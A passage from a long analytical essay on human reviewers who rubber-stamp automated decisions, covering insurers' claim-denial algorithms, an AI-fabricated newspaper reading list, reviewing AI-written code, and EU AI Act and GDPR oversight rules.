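UnitedHealth's best answer is that patients who recover early offset those who need longer. A spokesperson also told STAT that the 1 percent target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care.

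But recovery times vary too much for early departures to solve the problem reliably. One case manager had 27 patients. If each had a forecast of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and 1 percent of that is less than five days. If the standard deviation of each patient's stay around the forecast were five days, the standard deviation of the total would be 26 days. A case manager who gave every patient exactly the time they needed, using a forecast that was right on average, would then miss the target by chance about four times in ten, so ending each stay on the forecast date was a much safer way to meet it.

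The 2023 target also included "short stays", such as when a patient quickly returned to hospital. A patient who got worse and left early would presumably have improved the case manager's figure. The 2022 document didn't mention short stays, so the two targets may not be directly comparable.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told STAT that her supervisors held her to both targets. NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. She has reason to be critical, and most of STAT's other sources were anonymous, but the documents support her account of the targets.

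UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, can approve more days but can't deny them. On paper, this favoured patients, but the target penalised case managers for approving more days. Former case managers said they had even less discretion, and that naviHealth turned down most of their requests for extensions.

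The target in the documents applied to case managers, not to the medical directors who signed the denials. UnitedHealth also says it didn't base medical directors' pay on how many requests they approved or denied, and it has agreed to give documents showing this to the patients' families suing it. But the doctors relied on files the case managers had prepared. If a case manager has learned not to argue for more time, the doctor may find no objection to the forecast in the file.

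Objecting didn't always help either. In 2021 employees complained that the company was ending coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read all the documents in a case.

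As agreement approaches 100 percent, both c and o in the override formula approach zero, and the review adds a signature but no information about the patient. Such agreement can also make the forecast look more accurate than it is, because if staff end stays on the forecast date, the recorded stays will match the forecasts. NaviHealth's database includes other Medicare Advantage patients, so stays that insurers cut short could also make later forecasts shorter.

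The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in the families' lawsuit, cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The finding doesn't show how much of the increase came from the algorithm, because naviHealth had other restrictions too.

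Until November 2023, one of those restrictions prevented naviHealth's front-line staff from approving rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes. They had to send these requests to a medical director, who almost always refused, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth rejected this description and said that complicated cases needed a physician's expertise. Both accounts could be partly true, but review by a doctor doesn't protect patients if the doctor nearly always refuses.

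### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, could deny claims without opening the patient's file. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", matched tests and treatments with the conditions for which the company would cover them. If a claim didn't match the list, a computer marked it for denial, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

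Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many claims they had handled.

The system made it profitable to deny small claims. Former executives said that a normal denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and a doctor had to look at it, so Cigna often paid the claim instead. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Reviewing each claim properly would probably have cost more than that. The cost of the old reviews had therefore partly protected patients, and PxDx removed most of that cost while keeping the doctor's signature.

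Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found that it was medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

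Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. It also denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but didn't explain what they examine. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A list that a computer applies to claims is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, although it is hardly AI.

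Using a computer to match codes is fine. Medicare automatically rejects wrongly coded claims, but not on medical grounds. Cigna, however, told van Terheyden in a letter signed by a doctor that his test was not "medically necessary". The signature made a mismatch on a list look like a medical opinion about him.

Pressure to work quickly can have a similar effect even when doctors get a file. An article on the website of PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes a Cigna doctor named Day who checked nurses' recommendations against guidelines and patients' records. She cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues. She said some of them pasted in the denial a nurse had written and moved on.

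### The companies' defence in court

UnitedHealth's main defence is that only physicians deny care and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient. In February 2026, naviHealth had about 122 medical directors and 1,500 case managers who reviewed continuing stays. According to the company, case managers use nH Predict to plan for a patient's return home and to help decide when to review whether the patient still needs skilled care. The case managers make the final choice of date.

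Even on this account, the forecast can affect the outcome, because it influences when someone asks whether the patient should leave. UnitedHealth's lawyers also wrote that medical directors had never relied on nH Predict to refuse admission to a nursing home. They cited a sworn statement by the naviHealth executive Allysia Druga, but she didn't say in it that directors had never relied on the tool this way. She said that until May 2023 staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred an admission request to a medical director.

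Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, not on whether patients needed more care. UnitedHealth has a strong defence if the court accepts a doctor's signature as a decision, but the targets become important evidence if the doctor also has to exercise judgment.

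In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it evaluated case managers and whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. In September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether the families could represent other patients, or whether UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

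The case against Cigna is at a similar stage. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed some claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but let the plaintiffs try again. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and both sides were asking for more time, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna maintains that the lawsuit is based on a misunderstanding of PxDx.

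According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the 90 percent error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the families' complaint. The complaint alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but also that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Those patients probably had unusually strong cases, so the reversal rate doesn't measure how often the forecasts were wrong.

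### Who answered to the patients

These reviewers weren't accountability sinks in the way the agency translator is, because the lawsuits name the companies as defendants, not the doctors who signed the denials. NaviHealth did punish Lynch, but partly because her patients stayed longer than forecast. Nobody punished her for letting the algorithm cut off someone who was still ill, so an employee who always agreed with the forecast would have been less likely to be punished.

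The reviewers' main function was to legitimize the insurer's decisions to end payment. Medicare officials told STAT that a forecast alone can't justify ending payment and that a clinician has to reassess the patient first. A doctor's signature let the insurer present the end of payment as a medical decision, even if the doctor had added nothing to the forecast.

This is much closer to Davies's sink, in which the people affected can't reach anyone who can change the decision. Lynch told angry relatives that she was only a messenger and that a doctor made the final decision. Another employee had to phone nursing homes with denials and told them, "It's what they're making us do." Holly Hennessy's mother lost her coverage while still unable to put weight on a broken leg. Hennessy said she made about 100 phone calls to find out why the coverage had ended and where her mother could go. An appeal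 judge later ordered UnitedHealth to pay, but by then the bill was almost $40,000.

Davies's account doesn't fit perfectly, because managers at naviHealth did hear from patients through appeals. They treated the appeals mainly as a cost. One supervisor showed case managers how many extra days appeals had added to stays, and another told a case manager to request new records as soon as a patient won, which let the company begin another review. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, and lost a third a few days later. NaviHealth said it may issue another denial once an obstacle to going home is removed, or when it disagrees with the outside reviewer. It also said that, to improve its services, it asks patients why they appealed.

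### Laws that require a doctor's decision

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make the decision and consider the patient's own circumstances. The law is a reasonable response to fully automated denials, but it sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't ban targets for how often reviewers agree with the algorithm. It also wouldn't have helped Frances Walter, even if she had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

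Many states already required a doctor's involvement when ProPublica investigated PxDx, which Cigna had been using for over a decade. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's results would find it difficult to comply with state law. However, a regulator has to discover the rubber-stamping first, and a signed letter doesn't show how long the doctor spent on the case.

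There is little evidence on whether these laws change what insurers do. Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. NaviHealth stopped running nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023 and dropped its restrictions on nursing-home residents that November. The timing suggests that the coming rules or the publicity may have had some effect, although naviHealth said it dropped the restrictions because of an internal review.

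Federal inspectors later examined nursing home admission requests from June 2024, five months after the rules took effect. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers 19 insurers, which denied 12 percent of requests. Patients appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those. At least 17 percent of the denials were therefore probably wrong, and the real share could be much higher, because nobody reconsidered the denials that patients didn't appeal.

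NaviHealth denied 14 percent of the requests it handled, while insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11 percent. Insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's denials on appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered treats this as evidence against the algorithm, but UnitedHealth says naviHealth had stopped using nH Predict for these requests a year earlier. If that is true, the figures are evidence that a doctor's review can be a poor safeguard even when there is no forecast to copy.

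The inspectors have no comparable figures from before the rules, so they can't show whether denials became more or less accurate. They recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. The data would be more useful if they also included how long the doctor spent on the request and whether the doctor disagreed with the software. A regulator could then find doctors who never disagree with the software, even if no patient has sued.

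## People who check AI output in bulk: a newspaper supplement and software code

A language model can write a page of facts or code in seconds. Checking the page properly takes far longer, because the checker has to look up every fact or work out what every line does.

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement called "Heat Index". Only five of the 15 books it recommended were real, according to the NPR story *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (Connecticut Public, 2025). The fake ones included *Tidewater Dreams*, attributed to Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, attributed to Andy Weir and described as a thriller about a programmer who discovers that an AI system has become conscious.

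A freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, had used ChatGPT to come up with the books. The list was unsigned, but his name was on most of the other articles in the 64-page section, according to a 404 Media story that Miller (2025) quotes in *Sun-Times in AI flap*. Buscaglia said he always checked what AI gave him but hadn't this time.

Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, found errors beyond the books. One article quoted a food anthropologist at Cornell University who doesn't seem to exist. Another quoted a real man, Mark Ellison, as an official of a national park where he had never worked. Ellison said he had never communicated with Buscaglia.

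### Who checked the supplement

Buscaglia wrote the supplement for King Features, a unit of the publisher Hearst that sells comics, columns and special sections to newspapers. He told Beres and Warzel that he submitted a first draft and that King apparently accepted it without substantive changes. Bauder (2025) reported in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that it was unclear who at King was responsible for editing the supplement.

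Nobody at the Sun-Times' owner, Chicago Public Media, reviewed the section either. Victor Lim, a vice president at the company, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that it had never reviewed King's inserts because it assumed King did. The Inquirer's publisher said its newsroom wasn't involved, though both newspapers had put their logos on the cover.

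The Sun-Times' chief executive, Melissa Bell, was asked in her first months whether to keep running King's special sections. Bell wrote that she approved them without investigating deeply, and gave her reasoning as "Let's not sacrifice any revenue," according to Telander in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*.

King fired Buscaglia, saying he had broken its strict policy against using AI. Buscaglia told NPR that the mistake was "on me 100 percent." The Sun-Times didn't charge subscribers for the edition and promised to hold bought-in material to its own editorial standards. None of these reports mentions anyone else losing work.

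Doctorow thinks the job made such a mistake almost inevitable. He cites the experience of Jason Koebler of 404 Media, who wrote similar lists as an intern. Koebler worked with two other interns, supervised by an experienced journalist and backed by a fact-checking department. Buscaglia was doing the work of all these people, for dozens of articles.

Checking ten lists of 15 items, at five minutes an item, would take 12.5 hours, not counting the writing. The cover promised 303 things to do, taste and try, and checking them all at the same pace would take over 25 hours. Buscaglia did his freelance work at night, after a day job, and said he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. At that rate, someone who spent 75 minutes checking a 500-word list of 15 items would earn $12 an hour even if the writing took no time.

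But a shortage of time doesn't explain the book list very well. Ten of the 15 titles were fake, so anyone who looked up two at random had a 90 percent chance of finding at least one fake. Buscaglia, or an editor at King or either newspaper, could have done that in about ten minutes.

Doctorow concedes that he doesn't know whether anyone told Buscaglia to use AI, and King's policy prohibited it. Buscaglia chose the tool and could have changed any sentence, so he had more control than a typical reverse centaur and deserves much of the blame. But others could also have prevented the mistake. Three companies had arranged the work so that nobody checked it after him, and only he lost his job over it.

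### Doctorow's economic argument

Doctorow attributes cases like this to how companies pay for AI. He made the argument at length in his December 2025 lecture at the University of Washington. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Employers buy AI to save on wages. In his version, a boss dismisses a worker, keeps half of the salary and gives the other half to the AI company.
2. These employers therefore cut staff, starting with the best paid, who are often the most experienced.
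3. AI can't do the jobs of the people who left, so its work contains errors that somebody has to catch.
4. The people who stay can't catch them, because there is too much to check and the errors are rare and hard to see.

The conclusion is that the remaining workers' real function is to take the blame.

He also explains why AI companies would make such a promise. Investors pay more for a company they expect to grow. By his figures, they value each dollar Amazon earns at $36, but each dollar earned by Target, a mature retailer, at only $10. A company that already dominates its market has little room to grow there, so to keep its share price up it needs to convince investors that it can grow elsewhere, and replacing a large part of the world's paid work would offer a great deal of growth.

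Amazon's delivery drivers, Doctorow's other example, don't check a machine's work. By his account, cameras in the van watch where drivers look, deduct points for looking in the wrong direction, catch drivers who sing, and report those who miss their quota. The driver is there because the van can't drive itself or carry a parcel to the door. Like the warehouse pickers, the drivers work at a machine's pace but have no output to approve, so the third and fourth premises don't apply to them. Their complaint is about speed and surveillance, and it would be just as serious if the software never made a mistake.

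### How the premises hold up

The first premise is partly right. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The filing states that employees can use several AI agents for work that would traditionally need a larger team, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. This claim is a milder version of the sales pitch Doctorow describes.

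Employers may, however, want more work from the same people rather than the same work from fewer. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, when its model Claude was writing most of its code. Such a fast-growing company isn't typical, but it shows that a company can use AI heavily without cutting staff. AI can also be expensive. Since April 2026, Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, has exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding shares given to employees.

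Doctorow supports the second premise by citing the 500,000 workers whom technology companies laid off in three years, but that total doesn't show how many lost their jobs because of AI. The Sun-Times doesn't fit the premise well, because a fifth of its staff had accepted buyouts, at a time when its owner was short of money, two months before "Heat Index" appeared. A freelancer then used AI to produce the sort of section that, according to Telander, newspaper staff would once have written.

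The third premise, Doctorow's view that AI can't do your job because it only guesses the next word, has held up worst. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, replied that this view shows a complete misunderstanding of what AI is and where it is going. A year later, Miessler looks closer to the truth. Claude writes over 90 percent of the code contributions at a company with demanding engineering problems, and Microsoft's diagnostic system gets far more hard cases right than physicians do. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, but it is a large part of what Doctorow said AI would do badly.

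Doctorow now puts less weight on this premise. The introduction to *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, a June 2026 interview with the magazine Jacobin, calls worrying about whether AI can do your job "a blind alley". It identifies the danger as the bubble, and the bosses persuaded to replace workers with systems that don't do what the salesmen promise. This still assumes that the systems fall short. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review by a longtime admirer, accepts much of his thinking but disputes his cynicism about people who work on AI safety.

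His argument can hold without the third premise. If a machine is nearly always right, its reviewer has very little to correct and may add only a signature. The employer then has an accountability sink even though the AI can do the job. But fewer errors reach the public, so fewer people are harmed and the reviewer takes the blame less often.

Doctorow's example for the fourth premise is a programmer reading code written by AI. Programs often rely on libraries, ready-made code that other people publish. If two libraries have names that follow a pattern and a third doesn't, the AI may write the name that would have fitted the pattern, though no such library exists. A criminal who anticipates the mistake can publish a harmful library under that name, and the program will then install it. The name looks right, so a tired reviewer will probably miss the mistake.

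The risk is real, but a company can guard against it by keeping a list of approved libraries and having a computer block everything else. Reading more carefully is a poor defence. A program may easily catch an error that a person would struggle to see, so whether the fourth premise holds depends on what other checks the employer has.

### Whether the boom is a bubble

Doctorow also predicts that most AI companies will fail and that most of the big models will disappear because they cost too much to run. Anthropic's accounts contain evidence for and against this prediction. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. But it has also committed more than $500 billion to computing over a decade, and must pay much of this whether or not it uses the computers. Amazon and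 Google sell it computing power and are among its largest shareholders, so some of the money they invest returns to them as payment for computing.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. That is about $67 billion a year, while its computing commitments average $50 billion a year. The margin is thinner than it looks, because the company has other costs and thezvi puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

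Given these figures, the big models seem unlikely to vanish for lack of paying customers. There could still be a bubble, since investors can pay too much for something useful. Doctorow himself points out that WorldCom's fibre-optic cables outlasted the fraud that paid for them. But a crash wouldn't necessarily give reviewers enough time, because people would still use the surviving models, possibly with even fewer colleagues to check the results.

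### Code review when AI writes the code

Programmers are a better test of the fourth premise, because they face more AI output than almost anyone and keep detailed records of it. On most software teams, a programmer proposes a change to the shared code by submitting a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change takes effect. The colleague can comment, ask for corrections or approve it. Reviewers look for mistakes, and they also learn how the rest of the program works and teach less experienced colleagues.

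Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude instead of writing code line by line. In the third quarter of 2026, the average amount of code each engineer contributed per day was over 45 times the 2024 level. If an engineer spent half an hour a day reviewing code in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much at the same speed would take 22.5 hours a day.

The engineers therefore can't be reading all of it as closely as before. Claude also reviews code, and some of the new code may need little attention. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" or state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human changes. Those details would help show how much checking people still do.

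There is more detail in Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. Of the developers who had reviewed code before AI, 56 percent said that keeping up had become harder and 22 percent said it had become easier. The survey also asked whether particular problems had become more or less common:

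| Problem | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify the change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The author didn't respect the reviewer's time | 22% | 31% |

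The last two rows show that respondents weren't just complaining about everything, which makes the other rows more credible. But only about 9 percent of the developers invited took part, and those with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

Developers described this pressure in interviews. One had a target of merging three changes a week. Another said that managers considered how quickly AI could write code but not how long people took to review it. A third said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

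A second survey found similar difficulties. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69 percent of about 200 developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with code from AI agents, and 51 percent had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

### More approvals and fewer comments

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines what reviewers did in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, whereas surveys record what reviewers think they do. It compares the earlier and later reviews of 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. Together they completed 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

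The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth, comments on the code fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and requests for corrections fell by half. The typical wait between when a change was submitted and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The wait includes time in the queue, so the increase doesn't mean people spent longer reading.

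Yu and colleagues think reviewers got used to approving AI's work and inspected it less. The code changes weren't getting smaller, and approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Reviewers whose approvals rose the most also tended to cut back the most on comments.

Better code could also explain all of this. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and better code needs fewer comments. The rise in approvals tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is some evidence against this explanation. But experienced users may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. By the override formula, approving more often is an improvement if the additional approvals are correct, but the researchers had no defect data to check whether they were.

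Newman and colleagues didn't count defects either, though one of their interviewees described a bad one. An AI-written change to an email program fixed the intended problem but would almost always have spoiled how people viewed their mail. The team noticed only after accepting the change.

Evidence on speed has changed along with the tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 16 developers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR's follow-up suggested that AI did speed developers up, but the estimate was unreliable because many of them held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The 2025 slowdown is weak evidence about current models,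 but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason not to rely on surveys alone.

### Who has to approve a change

Organisations have set opposite rules on whether people must review code. Newman and colleagues report that Debian, a volunteer project that makes an operating system, and OWASP, a software security group, require a person to review every change. The company StrongDM tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." At one mid-sized company, managers ordered teams to double their output with AI, and machine review then largely replaced human review.

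Most rules fall in between. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63 percent of developers required approval or a warning before an agent did something risky, and 50 percent required extra human review of high-risk changes. Only 20 percent logged or audited what their agents did. The others might have trouble finding out what went wrong, even if they knew who had approved the action.

StrongDM's rule has one advantage over a rule that people satisfy by clicking a button, even though it sounds reckless. With no reviewer to blame, responsibility for a failure stays with whoever designed the system and its tests. Requiring a human signature on every change protects customers only if the company also limits how many changes each person has to sign.

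### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose that a change takes w hours to write and r hours to review. If AI writes it s times faster, the speed-up for the whole job is:

(w + r)/(w/s + r)

However fast the AI becomes, the overall speedup can never exceed (w + r)/r, where w is the time a person would take to write the change and r is the time needed to review it. If a change takes four hours to write and one to review, an AI that writes ten times faster makes the whole job about 3.6 times as fast, and even an AI that wrote instantly would make it only 5 times as fast.

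Review may also get slower, because an author who hasn't read the code can't explain it. The speed-up falls to 2.1 if the review takes two hours, and the AI saves no time if it takes five.

Unreviewed work also builds up. A team that submits 20 changes a day and can review 15 will have 100 waiting after four working weeks. It can submit less, add reviewers, find a faster way to check, or read each change less carefully. Reading less carefully is tempting because it saves time immediately, while the errors may not appear for months. In Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), Doctorow argues that companies make this worse by treating code itself as valuable. Code is valuable for what it can do, but somebody has to maintain every line.

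The work of checking may also fall on people who didn't ask for the code. A newcomer can now produce a change in minutes that takes a stranger an hour to reject. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people who review AI-written changes. About 61 percent said low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem, including 26 percent who called them a major one.

### Cheaper ways to check

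Automated tests are the most obvious remedy. A test runs the program and compares the result with the expected one, so a computer can repeat thousands of tests after every change. In Doctorow's own example of easy checking, a programmer who asks AI to make a web page look right in several browsers can open it in each of them. But tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for. If the same AI writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same wrong assumption. People stay in charge if they decide what the program must do and make sure the tests cover it.

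Sampling means checking some items thoroughly and leaving the rest. If a share p of the items is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among n items picked at random is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The number needed for a 95 percent chance is:

| Share of items that are wrong | Items to check |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Checking a sample would have stopped the book list almost immediately. Sampling is also a good way to estimate how often a system fails, but a poor way to catch a rare, dangerous error, such as one wrong dose in a long leaflet. The person who checks the sample is in charge only if they can reject the whole batch when they find a problem. Otherwise they can correct the errors in the sample, but those in the rest of the batch are still released.

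Reviewing by risk puts the most effort where a mistake would do the most harm. A team might read every line that handles payments and only glance at a change to a button's colour. This makes sense for the same reason that serious harm from missed errors can justify a reviewer, but somebody has to sort the changes correctly. Reviewers used to rely partly on knowing the author. One of Newman's interviewees said he could once go easier on colleagues whose code usually worked, but now had to treat every change as if an intern had written it. The team keeps control if it sets the boundary between high and low risk and sometimes checks the low-risk changes too, but not if a manager moves the boundary whenever the queue gets too long.

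In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82 percent of developers had used AI to help them review code, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it were slightly more likely to have trouble keeping up. The most likely explanation is that people with the most to review turn to AI, but nothing in the survey suggests that AI has solved the problem. Over half of those asked said the AI's comments missed something important at least half of the time. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that machine reviewers can save effort but can also add comments without making reviews any quicker.

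The developers' favourite remedy was to make authors check their own changes, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to review them. More than a quarter ranked it among the two most helpful they had seen. One said, "you must carefully review your own code before you're asking my time." The rankings measure opinion, and reviewers naturally like a rule that shifts work from them to someone else. Still, the rule is sensible because the author knows what the change is for and can still decide not to submit it.

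Producing less is the most direct remedy, but one of the less popular. Only 18 percent of the developers had used or seen a rule that blocked very large changes. Such a rule doesn't reduce the total if people split a big change into ten small ones, though small changes are easier to understand. A limit on the total would protect reviewers more than any other remedy because it would give them time to reject changes. It would also give up some of the speed the company bought the AI for, so an employer who measures output will probably try the other remedies first.

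### Engineers who prefer working this way

Doctorow grants that plenty of programmers love AI, and says they are almost always senior people who decide for themselves how to use it. They give it fiddly, easily checked tasks and keep the interesting puzzles.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71 percent said they now paid more attention when reviewing code to larger questions, such as whether a change was well designed and solved the right problem. One interviewee expected reviews to become much richer as AI took over the small corrections. Programmers also seem to take criticism less personally when they didn't write the code themselves.

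In the same survey, 56 percent of respondents said that reviewing left them more mentally drained than before, and 62 percent said that it felt less like mentoring. One engineer no longer felt that he was teaching colleagues, because they passed his comments straight to an AI.

Another engineer built his own reviewing agent when he realised he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. It collects possible problems from many code changes and ranks them, and he goes through them one at a time. He is reluctant to let it run without him, because reviewing is how he finds out what is happening in the product. He has as much control over his tool as any centaur, but he built it to cope with a volume of work he didn't choose.

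## Laws that require human oversight

Software companies can mostly decide whether a person has to approve what AI writes, but lawmakers have started to make that decision in fields such as hiring and lending. The most detailed rules are in two European Union (EU) laws. The AI Act of 2024 requires companies to have capable people oversee certain systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions that software makes by itself.

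### What the AI Act asks for

The AI Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems. Some are safety parts of products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. The others have uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including sorting job applications, assessing whether people can repay loans and helping to decide who gets public benefits.

The Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops the system, and the "deployer", which uses it. An employer that buys a program for screening CVs is normally a deployer. It becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on the program, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The European Commission publishes the official texts on its pages *Article 14*, which deals mainly with design, and *Article 26*, which deals with use.

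| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Build the system so that people can monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Provider |
| Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias | Provider |
| Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer |
| Monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may pose a serious risk | Deployer |
| Keep the system's logs, usually for at least six months | Deployer |
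| Tell affected workers, and people subject to its decisions, about the system | Deployer |

When a system identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

A deployer that followed Article 26 would give its overseers the skill to judge the system and the authority to overrule it. But neither article mentions time or limits how many cases one person may have to check, and Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources. An employer could train a reviewer, let her override anything, and then give her 1,000 files a day. A court could reasonably decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, or that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at that speed, but the text leaves this open. The Commission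 has to publish guidelines on both articles, which would be a good place to settle the question.

The duty to address automation bias is probably the weakest. Providers have to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this bias, but the students in the flying experiment Skitka described knew their automated aid could be wrong and still followed it.

Both articles sensibly place their duties on companies rather than on the overseer. However, they don't prohibit a company from setting targets for agreement with the machine, as naviHealth did. They also probably wouldn't help the agency translator, because Annex III doesn't include translation.

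### The delayed timetable

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products.

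A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so if a company sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same program for years without meeting Article 14. Employers who use it won't have to meet Article 26 either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

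The regulation kept the wording of both articles but reduced their reach. Machinery will get its own safety rules, meant to give a consistent level of protection. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for other products if the laws on those products protect people at least as well. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough; they only have to "take measures to support" this understanding. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need training once Article 26 applies.

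### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, prohibits using personal data to make fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, according to the National Law Review. Exceptions include decisions the person consents to and decisions necessary for a contract. In those cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in, and can contest the decision.

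The prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company can therefore avoid it by showing that a person took part, and courts have had to decide how much that person must do.

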